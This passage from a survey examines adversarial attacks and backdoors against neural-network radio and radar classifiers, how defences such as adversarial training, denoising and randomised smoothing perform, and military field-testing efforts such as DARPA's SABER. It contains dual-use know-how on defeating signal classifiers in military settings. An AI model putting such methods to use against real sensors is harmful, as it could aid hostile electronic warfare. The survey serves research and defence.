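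| Spectrum sensing | Transmits during measurements | No | Timing of slots and retraining |
| Satellite fingerprints | Inserts a series of accepted messages | No | Parameters and stored examples |

The amplifier attack and the one in the March study both alter real waveforms in principle, but they also require someone to change the labels, so "physical" in a paper's title does not mean that an attacker can succeed by transmission alone. A supplier who provides both recordings and labels can alter both, but a hostile transmitter can affect the labels only if the receiver's owner labels signals according to the transmitter's own claims about them.

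A clean-label backdoor would suit such a transmitter better. An opponent could add a trigger to every signal of one type while being recorded, let the analysts label those signals correctly, and later add the same trigger to signals of another type. The trigger would have to survive the channel, and the opponent would have to supply a large share of the recordings of the first type. Salmi and Bogucka list the hidden backdoor of 2023 among clean-label attacks but class it with work that manipulates data after reception. None of these studies planted a clean-label backdoor through transmission alone.

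## Defending radio classifiers and what the defences cost

Most defences against adversarial perturbations in radio come from image recognition. A defender can train the network on attacked signals, clean each signal before classifying it, restrict what the network can represent, or allow it to return no classification. Each defence has a drawback, usually lower accuracy on ordinary signals. Many published gains are also uncertain, because the tests used attackers who did not know about the defence.

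### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

*Dual-Domain Constraints* tested a filter placed in front of a classifier. The filter worked fairly well against ordinary perturbations but hardly at all against those computed to stay inside the signal's band. Testing only ordinary perturbations would have made it look like a good defence.

An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of almost all of them had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen using well-known techniques, and found that most of the defences added no robustness.

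Two of those techniques matter for radio. The first works against defences that contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs that step normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The second works against defences that behave randomly, and the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack works against every defence, so testers have to study each one to find its weak point.

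A test without an informed attacker is still useful for measuring how well a defence works against perturbations prepared for an older version of the network. But it can't show whether the defence removed the weakness or only moved it, and an opponent who captures a receiver or recognises a published design may find out which.

### Training on attacked signals

In adversarial training, the network learns from signals that already contain perturbations. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, applied it to modulation classifiers. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

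(1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is a training signal, yᵢ its label and δᵢ the perturbation. The inner step finds a perturbation that damages the current network's performance, and the outer step adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies the perturbed signal correctly. Because the network keeps changing, the program must compute new perturbations throughout training. With the seven steps that Maroto and colleagues used, this takes roughly eight times as much computing as ordinary training.

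The tests used a residual network on RML2018.01A, which includes many very noisy signals, so accuracy was modest even without an attack. The attacker had full access to the defended network and used 20 steps. The columns give the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR).

| Training | No attack | −25 dB | −20 dB | −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| With perturbations at −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
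| With perturbations at −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

At −20 dB, the defence raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points under attack and lowered it by about 25 without one. By these figures, the defended network labels more signals correctly overall only if the attacker perturbs more than about 63 per cent of them. For a smaller network, the threshold is about 29 per cent, because the defence raised accuracy under attack from 5.1 to 25.1 per cent and lowered accuracy without an attack from 45.2 to 37.2 per cent.

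Some of the loss may be unavoidable. In an experiment on the older RML2016.10a data, the defended network could no longer tell 16-QAM from 64-QAM, and Maroto and colleagues suspect that the perturbation was strong enough to change the true class. The geometry supports this, since moving every 64-QAM point to the nearest 16-QAM point takes a PSR of only about −13 dB, and a perturbation at −20 dB covers nearly half that distance. If the signal is also noisy, the correct class may be impossible to determine.

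Adversarial training also changed what the network relied on. The researchers computed perturbations to make a QPSK signal look like BPSK. To fool the defended network, the perturbation pushed the symbols toward real BPSK positions, as it would have to against an ideal classifier. The ordinary network was fooled even though the symbols moved less in that direction. *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (2022) builds on this by replacing the training labels with probabilities from a classical statistical classifier, so the network learns to be uncertain about ambiguous signals instead of being forced to pick one label.

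Adversarial training protects a classifier less well against attacks unlike those it was trained on. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler trained VT-CNN2 on one-step perturbations of a single strength. This helped against perturbations of similar strength but could do harm when the strength was very different. They therefore built a two-stage system. The first stage is a network that estimates which of four strength levels the perturbation has, and it is right 72 per cent of the time. It then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that level.

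At high signal-to-noise ratios (SNR), this system was about 76 per cent accurate on clean signals and about 60 per cent accurate under one-step attacks that reduced VT-CNN2 to 10 per cent. Against DeepFool attacks, a system trained on one-step perturbations improved on VT-CNN2 by only 8 per cent, but training on DeepFool perturbations brought accuracy to 57 per cent. The attacker in these tests apparently computed the perturbations on the original network. An informed attacker could also try to make the first stage estimate the strength incorrectly and choose the wrong classifier.

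*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) likewise found that adversarial training does fairly well against attacks like those used in training. Its own defence begins with a network that detects attacks. This detector was more accurate against stronger perturbations and less accurate against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier.

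### Cleaning the signal first

A defender can leave the classifier alone and try to remove the perturbation. Liu and colleagues designed a denoising network for this purpose. During training, a program mixes a clean signal x with random noise n:

x_t = t x + (1 − t) n

At t = 1 the mixture is the clean signal x, and at t = 0 it is pure noise. The network learns to recover x from mixtures of every proportion. It is a small transformer that cuts a signal of 1,024 samples into 64 pieces and compares them. In use, the defender gives it the received signal and a start time, the value of t that sets how clean the signal is assumed to be. A lower start time removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal.

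The researchers tested the defence on RML2018.01A signals at an SNR of 10 dB. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after cleaning. PGD is the multi-step attack, and the figure in brackets is the largest change it could make to any number in the signal. DeepFool ran for five steps.

| Start time | No attack | PGD (0.1) | PGD (0.2) | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
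| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% | 50.5% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 71.5% |

Liu and colleagues chose a start time of 0.85 as a compromise. Accuracy on unattacked signals was still rising at 0.90, so denoising at 0.85 lowered it by at least ten percentage points. Adversarial training did worse on the same data, with an accuracy of about 64 per cent on unattacked signals and only 30 per cent against DeepFool. It also took 14.68 hours on a graphics card, compared with 1.21 hours for the denoiser, which learns from clean signals and needs no attacks during training.

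However, the study describes no attack computed through the denoiser and the classifier together. The first row of the table also suggests that the attacker ignored the denoiser. At a start time of 0.70, the system was slightly more accurate under the weaker PGD attack than under no attack, which would be very odd if the attacker had targeted the whole system. DeepFool stops as soon as a signal crosses the classifier's decision boundary, so even a slight correction can bring the signal back, which explains the good results against it.

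Similar defences for images have proved much weaker than they first appeared when put through better tests. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced one such system's accuracy to 46.88 per cent, from 70.64 per cent under an earlier adaptive attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) also found the usual tests unsuitable and recommended a stronger one. These systems were hard to test partly because they clean an image in dozens of steps, and computing the gradient through all of them needs too much memory. *ADBM* (2024) avoided this problem by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. The radio denoiser, as its procedure is written, cleans a signal in a single pass, so an informed attacker would not face this obstacle.

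The denoising autoencoder, an older and simpler design, compresses the signal through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler put one in front of VT-CNN2. Accuracy reached 50 per cent at high SNR against weak perturbations (a PSR of about −16 dB) but fell to nearly 10 per cent against stronger ones.

Filtering has the smallest drawbacks. In *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that most signals in RML2016.10a occupy low frequencies, while perturbations spread more widely. For ten of the 11 modulations, a low-pass filter weakened the perturbation by 0.1 to 2.1 dB more than it weakened the signal. For single-sideband AM, it weakened the signal by 9.8 dB and the perturbation by only 3 dB. Combining filtering with added noise raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 19 per cent on average. However, an attacker who keeps the perturbation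 within the signal's band would avoid most of the filter's effect.

### Forcing the signal through a limited set of codes

A small perturbation can change a network's internal numbers slightly at every layer until the answer changes. Vector quantisation interrupts this by replacing each group of internal numbers with the nearest entry from a fixed list. A perturbation too small to change which entry is nearest usually has no effect on later layers.

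Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic's network learns a list of 128 entries during training. It turns a signal of 1,024 samples into 64 groups of numbers and replaces each group with one entry from the list. Identifying an entry takes 7 bits, so the whole signal takes 448 bits, compared with 65,536 for the original samples. In one version, a classifier reads the codes directly. In the other, a decoder rebuilds the signal from the codes and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

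The version that reads the codes was 99.47 per cent accurate on clean signals, compared with 100 per cent for the ordinary network. Under a multi-step attack that could change each number by 0.1, it was about 90 per cent accurate, while the ordinary network fell to about 33 per cent. The version that rebuilds the signal did slightly better, with more than 95 per cent accuracy against small and medium perturbations. A similar system without the fixed list was only 54 per cent accurate under the multi-step attack, so the list seems to help the classifier resist attacks.

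These are the best figures of any defence described here, and the defence barely reduces accuracy on clean signals. However, the test was fairly easy because it used six quite different waveforms, very little noise and no radio channel.

The attacker's knowledge also differed between the two versions. The attack on the classifier that reads the codes used the defended network's own parameters, while the attack on the version that rebuilds the signal apparently used only the ordinary classifier behind it. Even the first attack may have been weaker than it looks, because choosing the nearest entry has no usable gradient and this network also chooses partly at random. Tramèr and colleagues describe special techniques for both situations, but the study reports using neither. Some of the 90 per cent may therefore reflect the attacker's poor gradient rather than a network without nearby errors.

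### Refusing doubtful signals

*Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* describes a classifier that can reject a signal instead of labelling it. VT-CNN2 processes the signal as usual, but a second classifier scores each modulation using the output of VT-CNN2's last internal layer. If the highest score is below a threshold, the system rejects the signal.

The researchers reasoned that a perturbation's effect grows from layer to layer. They compared the network's internal values with and without a perturbation, and found that it changed the last layer's values much more than random noise of equal power did. They also trained VT-CNN2 to be less confident by adding noise to the signals and setting the correct label's target to about 0.91 instead of 1.

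They set the threshold so that the system rejects 10 per cent of the clean signals it would otherwise classify correctly, which reduces its clean accuracy by a tenth. The table gives results at an SNR of 10 dB for perturbations with a hundredth and a tenth of the signal's power.

| Modulation | Undefended, −20 dB | Defended, −20 dB | Undefended, −10 dB | Defended, −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0% | 2.1% |
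| 8-PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| 4-PAM | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| 64-QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| GFSK | 74.5% | 89.5% | 1.3% | 36.3% |
| Single-sideband AM | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |

The attacker knew about the defence and looked for perturbations that would produce a wrong label with a score above the threshold, but took only one gradient step toward each wrong label. Multi-step attacks usually do more damage, so they would probably lower the defended figures above.

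The scoring also favours the defence, because it counts every signal rejected during an attack as a success. A system that rejected everything would therefore score 100 per cent under attack. Rejection does warn an operator and saves the effort of decoding a signal with the wrong scheme, but the operator still doesn't know the modulation, so an opponent who only wanted to hide it has succeeded.

### A guarantee against small perturbations

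Randomised smoothing is the main defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of a signal, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one, and takes the network's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation shorter than R can change that answer, where

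R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p₂ is the probability that it gets the second most common label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the signal. In the worst case, the border between two labels is flat and the perturbation moves the cloud straight toward it. If 90 per cent of the cloud is on the correct side, its centre is 1.28σ from the border, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Most copies therefore keep the correct label under any perturbation smaller than 1.28σ, whatever the network and however much the attacker knows.

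For radio, the guarantee covers only very weak perturbations. The following figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published result. Suppose the input has 256 numbers, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1. Then R is 1.28σ, and the strongest perturbation covered has an energy of R², or about 1.64σ². The noise that the defender adds has an energy of about 256σ², so the perturbation must be at least about 22 dB weaker than that noise.

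Two studies of VT-CNN2, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* and the filtering study by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, got good results with smoothing noise of σ = 0.001. In RML2016.10a, this noise is about 16 dB weaker than the signal, so the guarantee covers perturbations only up to a PSR of about −38 dB. The attack that Maroto and colleagues used at −20 dB was about 60 times as powerful as that limit, and the universal perturbation that halved VT-CNN2's accuracy at −10 dB was about 600 times as powerful. The smoothed network may well survive stronger perturbations, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

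Adding more noise would extend the guarantee, but covering a PSR of −20 dB under the same assumptions would require noise about 2 dB stronger than the signal, and 90 per cent of the copies would then rarely agree. Using more copies extends the guarantee only slowly. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used 10,000 copies and a confidence of 99.9 per cent. Even if every copy gets the same label, these settings support a p₁ of only about 0.9993, which gives R = 3.2σ, or a perturbation 14 dB below the added noise.

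Classifying the copies also takes time. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, which took 15 seconds for small images and 110 seconds for large ones. An answer without a guaranteed radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. A receiver that takes two million samples a second fills 15,625 windows of 128 samples each second. With 100 copies of each window, the network would have to run about 1.6 million times a second, so a defender would probably smooth only the most important signals.

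If the vote is close, the system abstains. In an example from the channel-aware study, the network labelled 20 noisy copies of a perturbed 64-QAM signal, 14 as 64-QAM and 6 as 16-QAM. The majority was right, but the system abstained because the margin was too small for 95 per cent confidence. An attacker can aim for an abstention by using a perturbation slightly shorter than R to make the vote nearly even without changing the winner.

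A clear vote doesn't prove that the label is correct either. It shows which label the network assigns most often near the received signal. That is guaranteed to be the original label only if the perturbation was shorter than R, and Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler point out that a wireless defender can rarely set a meaningful limit on the attacker's power.

Adding noise only during training doesn't guarantee robustness, but it adds no overhead once the network is in use. In the channel-aware study, a small amount of noise made VT-CNN2 more accurate at every perturbation strength tested, partly because the extra noisy copies enlarged a rather small training set.

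### Several receivers

A perturbation from a separate emitter has to arrive with the right phase, which is hard to achieve at two antennas at once. Suppose two antennas are 6.25 centimetres apart, half a wavelength at 2.4 GHz. The target transmitter is straight ahead and the attacker is 30 degrees to one side. The perturbation travels about 3 centimetres farther to one antenna than to the other, which creates a phase difference of 90 degrees. If it arrives at one antenna with the ideal phase, it has almost no effect at the other.

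An attacker who knows about both antennas can choose a phase halfway between the best phase for each. The error is then 45 degrees at each antenna, and the perturbation keeps 71 per cent of its effect at both, so doubling the power restores the full effect. This fits the channel-aware study, where an attack tuned to one receiver had no effect on a second but a joint design fooled both. The defender gains more if the phases differ by 180 degrees, as they would with the attacker directly to the side. In that case, if both antennas feed the same network, a weak perturbation that raises the network's loss at one antenna lowers it at the other.

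Using two antennas doesn't help against a transmitter that perturbs its own signal, because the signal and the perturbation travel together and reach both antennas in the same relation to each other. It also helps little against an attacker in line with the target transmitter.

Comparing labels from several receivers requires at least one extra receiver, a shared clock and a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose three receivers each label 80 per cent of clean signals correctly and make independent errors. If the system accepts a label only when all three agree, it accepts the correct one 51 per cent of the time. With a majority vote the figure is about 90 per cent, but an attacker then needs to fool only two receivers. Real errors would overlap, since a noisy signal is noisy for every receiver, so requiring agreement would reject fewer correct labels and a majority vote would improve accuracy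 less.

Using several networks at one receiver is a less resource-intensive variation. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler averaged the outputs of six networks, three using time-domain samples and three using frequency-domain data. At high SNR and a PSR of about −16 dB, the combined system was nearly 50 per cent accurate, compared with more than 60 per cent for the two-stage system. The frequency-domain networks were less accurate to begin with, and running six networks takes more computing than running one.

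### Signals and timing the attacker cannot predict

A radar can change its pulse faster than an attacker can compute a new perturbation, which took 0.8 seconds in the jamming study. Random changes also help against copies of older pulses, as random chirp phases did in the car-radar experiment, but not against a repeater that copies the current pulse.

A radar that varies its waveform to resist copying needs a transmitter that can produce many waveforms and a filter that changes with them. Because the radar measures speed by comparing the phases of successive echoes, it also has to correct for every change in waveform. Waveforms that resist copying may be worse at separating a weak echo from a strong one nearby.

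An eavesdropper can choose where to cut the signal into windows, although it can't choose the waveform. A tailored perturbation works less well if the classifier's windows start at different points from the attacker's, so a receiver could classify several windows with random starting points and take a vote among the results. Collecting nine separate windows of 128 samples at two million samples a second takes about 0.6 milliseconds, which is a short delay for a spectrum monitor but longer than some transmissions last. This defence would do little against universal perturbations, which work at almost any offset.

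### Classical detectors beside the network

A classical modulation classifier calculates how probable the received samples are under each scheme. If the noise power is N and a scheme has M possible points s, the probability density of one received symbol x is

p(x) = (1/M) Σ_s exp(−|x − s|²/N) / (πN)

The program multiplies the results for all symbols and picks the scheme with the highest product. To fool it, an attacker has to move the symbols much of the way toward another scheme's points. Turning BPSK into QPSK takes a PSR of about −8 dB when there is little noise, because the symbols have to move half the distance. Turning 64-QAM into 16-QAM takes only about −19 dB, so even a perfect classifier would be vulnerable to that change.

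Maroto and colleagues note that this method is optimal when the designer knows how the channel alters the signal, but that the exact calculation is impractical and real systems use approximations. If the phase, timing or frequency is unknown, the receiver must repeat the calculation for many possible values. A network avoids this repetition, so a defender might run the classical method only when a decision is important. If the two disagree, the operator knows that something is unusual but not which result is right. On dense modulations and poor channels, they would often disagree even without an attack.

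Simpler measurements need little enough computation to run all the time. Adesina and colleagues suggest monitoring the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power and how widely its samples vary. A power detector can complement a neural network that detects drones, because a perturbation that hides the drone from the network adds power to the band. On a quiet frequency, the power detector can report a transmission without identifying it. In a band full of Wi-Fi, it would report one almost constantly, and raising its threshold to prevent this would also make it miss distant drones.

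Checks against physics work best on data that someone altered after reception. A bright reflector inside a radar shadow is impossible, so software can treat it as evidence of tampering. A perturbation from a real transmitter obeys the laws of physics and would pass such a check. A camera or microphone helps more against this kind of attack because radio perturbations don't affect it. However, cameras and microphones have a shorter range than many radio receivers, and the system needs a rule for when only one sensor reports a target. Letting either sensor raise an alarm increases false alarms, while requiring both to agree means an attacker needs to blind only one.

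## What has been shown outside the laboratory

Published attacks on radio classifiers range from calculations on stored data to transmissions across an office. The table sorts them by how much of a real engagement the tests included.

| Stage | What it adds | Attacks on neural networks that have reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | A computed pattern, added to stored data | Perturbed device fingerprints, reflectors in SAR images, perturbed radar jamming |
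| Simulated channel | Modelled noise, fading and timing errors | Perturbed and disguised modulations, some radio backdoors |
| Transmission in a room | Real amplifiers, antennas and reflections | A hidden drone, forged device fingerprints, misled Wi-Fi sensing, a backdoor triggered by a metal plate |
| Field exercise | Distance, movement, weather and a defender who can react | No known public example |
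| Combat | An opponent who adapts, and a commander who has other options | No known public example |

Two other kinds of deception have progressed further outside the laboratory, but neither exploited a neural network. Researchers spoofed a car's radar in a parking lot, and Ukrainians reportedly sent false drone broadcasts to AeroScope, a drone-detection system, in wartime.

The attacker's access to the target network matters as well as the stage of testing, because a test with real transmitters can still give the attacker a copy of that network. The drone experiment computed its waveform on surrogate networks instead, but the drones were not flown during the test.

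### DARPA's SABER programme

Adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to prospective contractors on 12 March 2025. Nathaniel Bastian, an army lieutenant colonel, was starting the SABER programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The same slide cites a study of physical attacks, so he was not denying that they exist. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly worked in laboratory conditions, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. Bastian also had a reason to stress the gap, since he was asking companies to help fill it.

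SABER pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team combines physical objects, adversarial AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. For example, it might steal a model's parameters through a cyberattack and use them to compute a pattern for a printed patch. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

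The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two planned exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle drives across rough terrain to a goal while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, the red team tries to make autonomous rotary-wing drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week. The first experiment measures what existing tools can do, and the other three test new ones.

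The red team gets no passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model parameters in advance. However, DARPA says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it will try several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". The exercises could therefore show how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker in the field.

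DARPA scores the red team with the formula

effectiveness = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

where P is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and that the first experiment gives P = 0.8 and T = C = 0.6. The score is then 1/0.7, or 1.43. DARPA wants a 40 per cent improvement by the last experiment, which would be a score of 2. The team could get there by halving P to 0.4, or by leaving P at 0.8 and cutting both time and cost to 0.2. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that the attacks do more damage.

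### Whether SABER tests radio sensing

The ground vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. The drone will probably have only cameras and perhaps thermal imaging. This list is uncertain. One prospective contractor assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, and would have only cameras and lidar. DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider several sensors, but did not confirm which.

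If the vehicle does carry radar, it would presumably use it to navigate, not to identify emitters or targets. In SABER, electronic warfare is mainly a way to deliver an attack. The solicitation's example is a transmission that alters sensor data subtly enough to act as an adversarial perturbation.

Another prospective contractor asked about drones whose software-defined radios use AI to detect and characterise signals. DARPA answered that this was "fine" if the radio system enabled the AI to do its job. The programme could therefore cover radio classifiers, but neither exercise is built around one.

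SABER also leaves out conventional jamming and cyberattacks that do not work through the AI, so it can show whether adversarial attacks work in the field, but not whether a jammer could achieve the same effect for less.

### Contracts but no public results

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the known contracts came later. The agency awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million on 1 February 2026 (DARPA, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same day, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

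If the two-year schedule began in February 2026, the ground exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Three of the four ground experiments could be over by December 2026, but DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It may never publish the most useful ones, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA must approve every publication in advance.

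### RAND's sceptical analysis

In December 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic work implies. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, uses a scenario in which American forces search photographs, SAR images and intercepted communications with AI to find a valuable enemy asset. They argue that such attacks require too much knowledge and are hard to deliver, and that ordinary methods of hiding objects are often cheaper and more effective. They did not study decoys or attacks delivered by breaking into a computer network.

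In a field test with a camera, researchers drove a Jeep carrying printed adversarial patches through the desert and filmed it from a drone. On a computer, the patches had reduced detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, they stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, even though the researchers had designed them with full knowledge of the detectors. To work at the distances at which military aircraft operate, a patch might have to be as large as a football field.

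This is good evidence that an attack that works on a computer may fail outdoors, but the reason does not apply directly to radio. A printed pattern fails at a distance because the camera can no longer resolve it, whereas a radio perturbation has to arrive with enough power and the right phase.

For SAR, the RAND team simulated a corner reflector on top of each vehicle. The detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 on a scale of 100, while reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its average precision was 56. They also point out that bright reflectors attract attention. A transmitter good enough to alter a SAR image could fool human analysts too, so an enemy would have little reason to target only the AI.

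The retraining result assumes the defender has noticed the reflectors. It also involved only a single reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues later optimised layouts of four reflectors and fooled a classifier 69 per cent of the time. Both studies relied on simulation, so neither shows what would happen on a real flight.

The evidence on intercepted signals is the least relevant to radio classifiers, because RAND tested voice recordings. A program identified the speaker correctly 82 per cent of the time. An adversarial perturbation lowered this to 70 per cent, static to 56 per cent and a reduced sampling rate to 32 per cent. The comparison favoured the two cruder methods, static and reduced sampling, because the researchers had computed the perturbation to fool a different kind of program, one that transcribes speech.

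Zhang and colleagues also sent ordinary and perturbed recordings over a radio link. Both arrived too noisy for the transcription program, so the test could not show whether the perturbation would have survived a better link. They did not test a modulation classifier, a fingerprinting system or a radio drone detector.

### Does the attacker know enough?

RAND's figures only partly support its argument about the attacker's knowledge. In a test on small photographs, a network was 73 per cent accurate without an attack. An attacker with the network's parameters reduced that to 8 per cent, and an attacker with neither its design nor its training data reduced it to 18 per cent. The researchers suggest that the data may have been so uniform that the second attacker's surrogate network closely resembled the target.

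Knowledge of the detector mattered more in the digital tests on drone detectors, where an attacker without a copy of the detector hid the drone much less reliably. A real opponent would probably know even less than that attacker and would have trouble finding out whether an attack had worked.

Supporters of the technique answer that armies capture equipment. An attacker can copy a model by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs, which The Republic of Agora (2023) describes as a step from a black-box to a white-box attack. This is hard to do to a distant receiver that only listens, but an engineer could do it to a captured one. Captured equipment helped with chaff in the Second World War and with drone frequencies in Ukraine.

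This argument is plausible, but there is no known public case of anyone recovering a radio classifier from captured equipment and using it to compute a working attack. Encryption or tamper protection might prevent this. Retraining the network might not be enough, because in the protocol experiments by Krunz and colleagues, perturbations worked nearly as well on a network of the same design trained from a different random start.

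A model's owner could keep spare models and switch to one if the first model's parameters were stolen. RAND tried this by dividing the training data among three models. Under a black-box attack, each was 10 to 12 per cent accurate, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data. The spares would make stolen parameters less useful, but they would be weaker against attackers who had not stolen any.

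An attacker can also steal parameters from a computer network. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Such defence would make the theft harder, but it cannot stop an antenna from receiving a transmitted perturbation.

### Are jamming, decoys and silence better?

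Whether an attacker should use jamming or a computed perturbation depends on the goal. An army needs a jammer to cut a drone's control link, because a perturbation that changes a classifier's label leaves the link working. Either method could confuse a modulation classifier, but Flowers and colleagues found that plain noise needed about six times as much power as a computed perturbation to do equal damage. For a transmitter on a truck, that extra power may be much easier to obtain than a copy of the enemy's neural network.

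Ordinary methods have drawbacks too. Radio silence and fibre-optic cables both limit what a drone can do, and a detector's operator will notice something is wrong if noise is strong enough to blind it. Still, these methods require no knowledge of a neural network, and soldiers can recognise how they fail.

They also tend to remain useful after the enemy discovers them. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack works only once if the defender notices it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. Retraining is probably harder for radio than they suggest, because adversarial training has drawbacks and updates take time to test. Still, an attacker would have to expect the attack to stop working before long, and might save it for an important operation.

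### What low power and selectivity are worth

The case for adversarial signals is stronger when the attacker wants to avoid notice. Suppose a jammer's noise has to reach a detector with ten times the power of a drone's signal, while a perturbation needs only a tenth of the signal's power. Sent from the same place, the perturbation takes a hundredth of the jammer's power. In open air, an enemy could then detect the transmitter from only a tenth as far away as the jammer, which matters to a crew that expects artillery fire.

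This advantage mostly disappears if the transmitter is on the drone. The drone's own signal is ten times as strong as the perturbation, so it would reveal the drone's position to a direction finder anyway.

In the office test, the detectors still found most signals from the other drones, so an operator might have kept trusting the detectors. This selectivity is harder to achieve with a jammer. It would also be harder to maintain with a drone in flight.

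An attack that hides an object also has to work almost continuously. RAND calculated that a camera-based detector fooled 99 per cent of the time would still detect a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second. At the same success rate, a drone detector that produces a spectrogram every 8.5 milliseconds would correctly detect the drone about every 0.85 seconds. Both figures assume that the attack fails independently on each frame or spectrogram, whereas a perturbation that fools one spectrogram will probably fool the next similar one. If the failures are independent, however, tracking software could follow the drone from the few correct detections.

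A second kind of sensor makes hiding even harder. RAND recommends combining sensors, and an article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, urges armed forces to use independent ones. RAND warns that a simple majority vote among sensors may not be enough, citing a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, but its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her previous track each time.

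### What missing evidence can show

Singh (2025), writing on air power, contrasts RAND's view with reports of attacks on real systems for driving, face recognition and robot navigation. These reports are evidence that adversarial attacks can work in the physical world, but not that armed forces use them against radio classifiers.

Military secrecy could hide both successful and failed attacks. An army that had found a weakness in an enemy's detector would have good reason to keep quiet, and the enemy might never learn why it missed a drone. Academic papers, by contrast, are biased toward successful attacks, which are easier to publish. The RAND team could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that their designers had picked the best examples.

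How much the silence means depends on how likely a success would be to become public. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent belief that an army has used such an attack in combat. If a single secret use would stay hidden 80 per cent of the time, the lack of reports lowers that belief only to about 17 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.17

Widespread use would be harder to hide than a few secret trials. Suppose widespread use initially seemed 20 per cent likely and had only a 20 per cent chance of staying secret. The lack of public reports would then lower its probability to about 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but the difference in how easily the two could be hidden is realistic. Reports of the AeroScope deceptions appeared while the war was still going on, although both sides had reasons for secrecy. The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence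 against routine use of adversarial radio signals, but weak evidence against a few secret trials.
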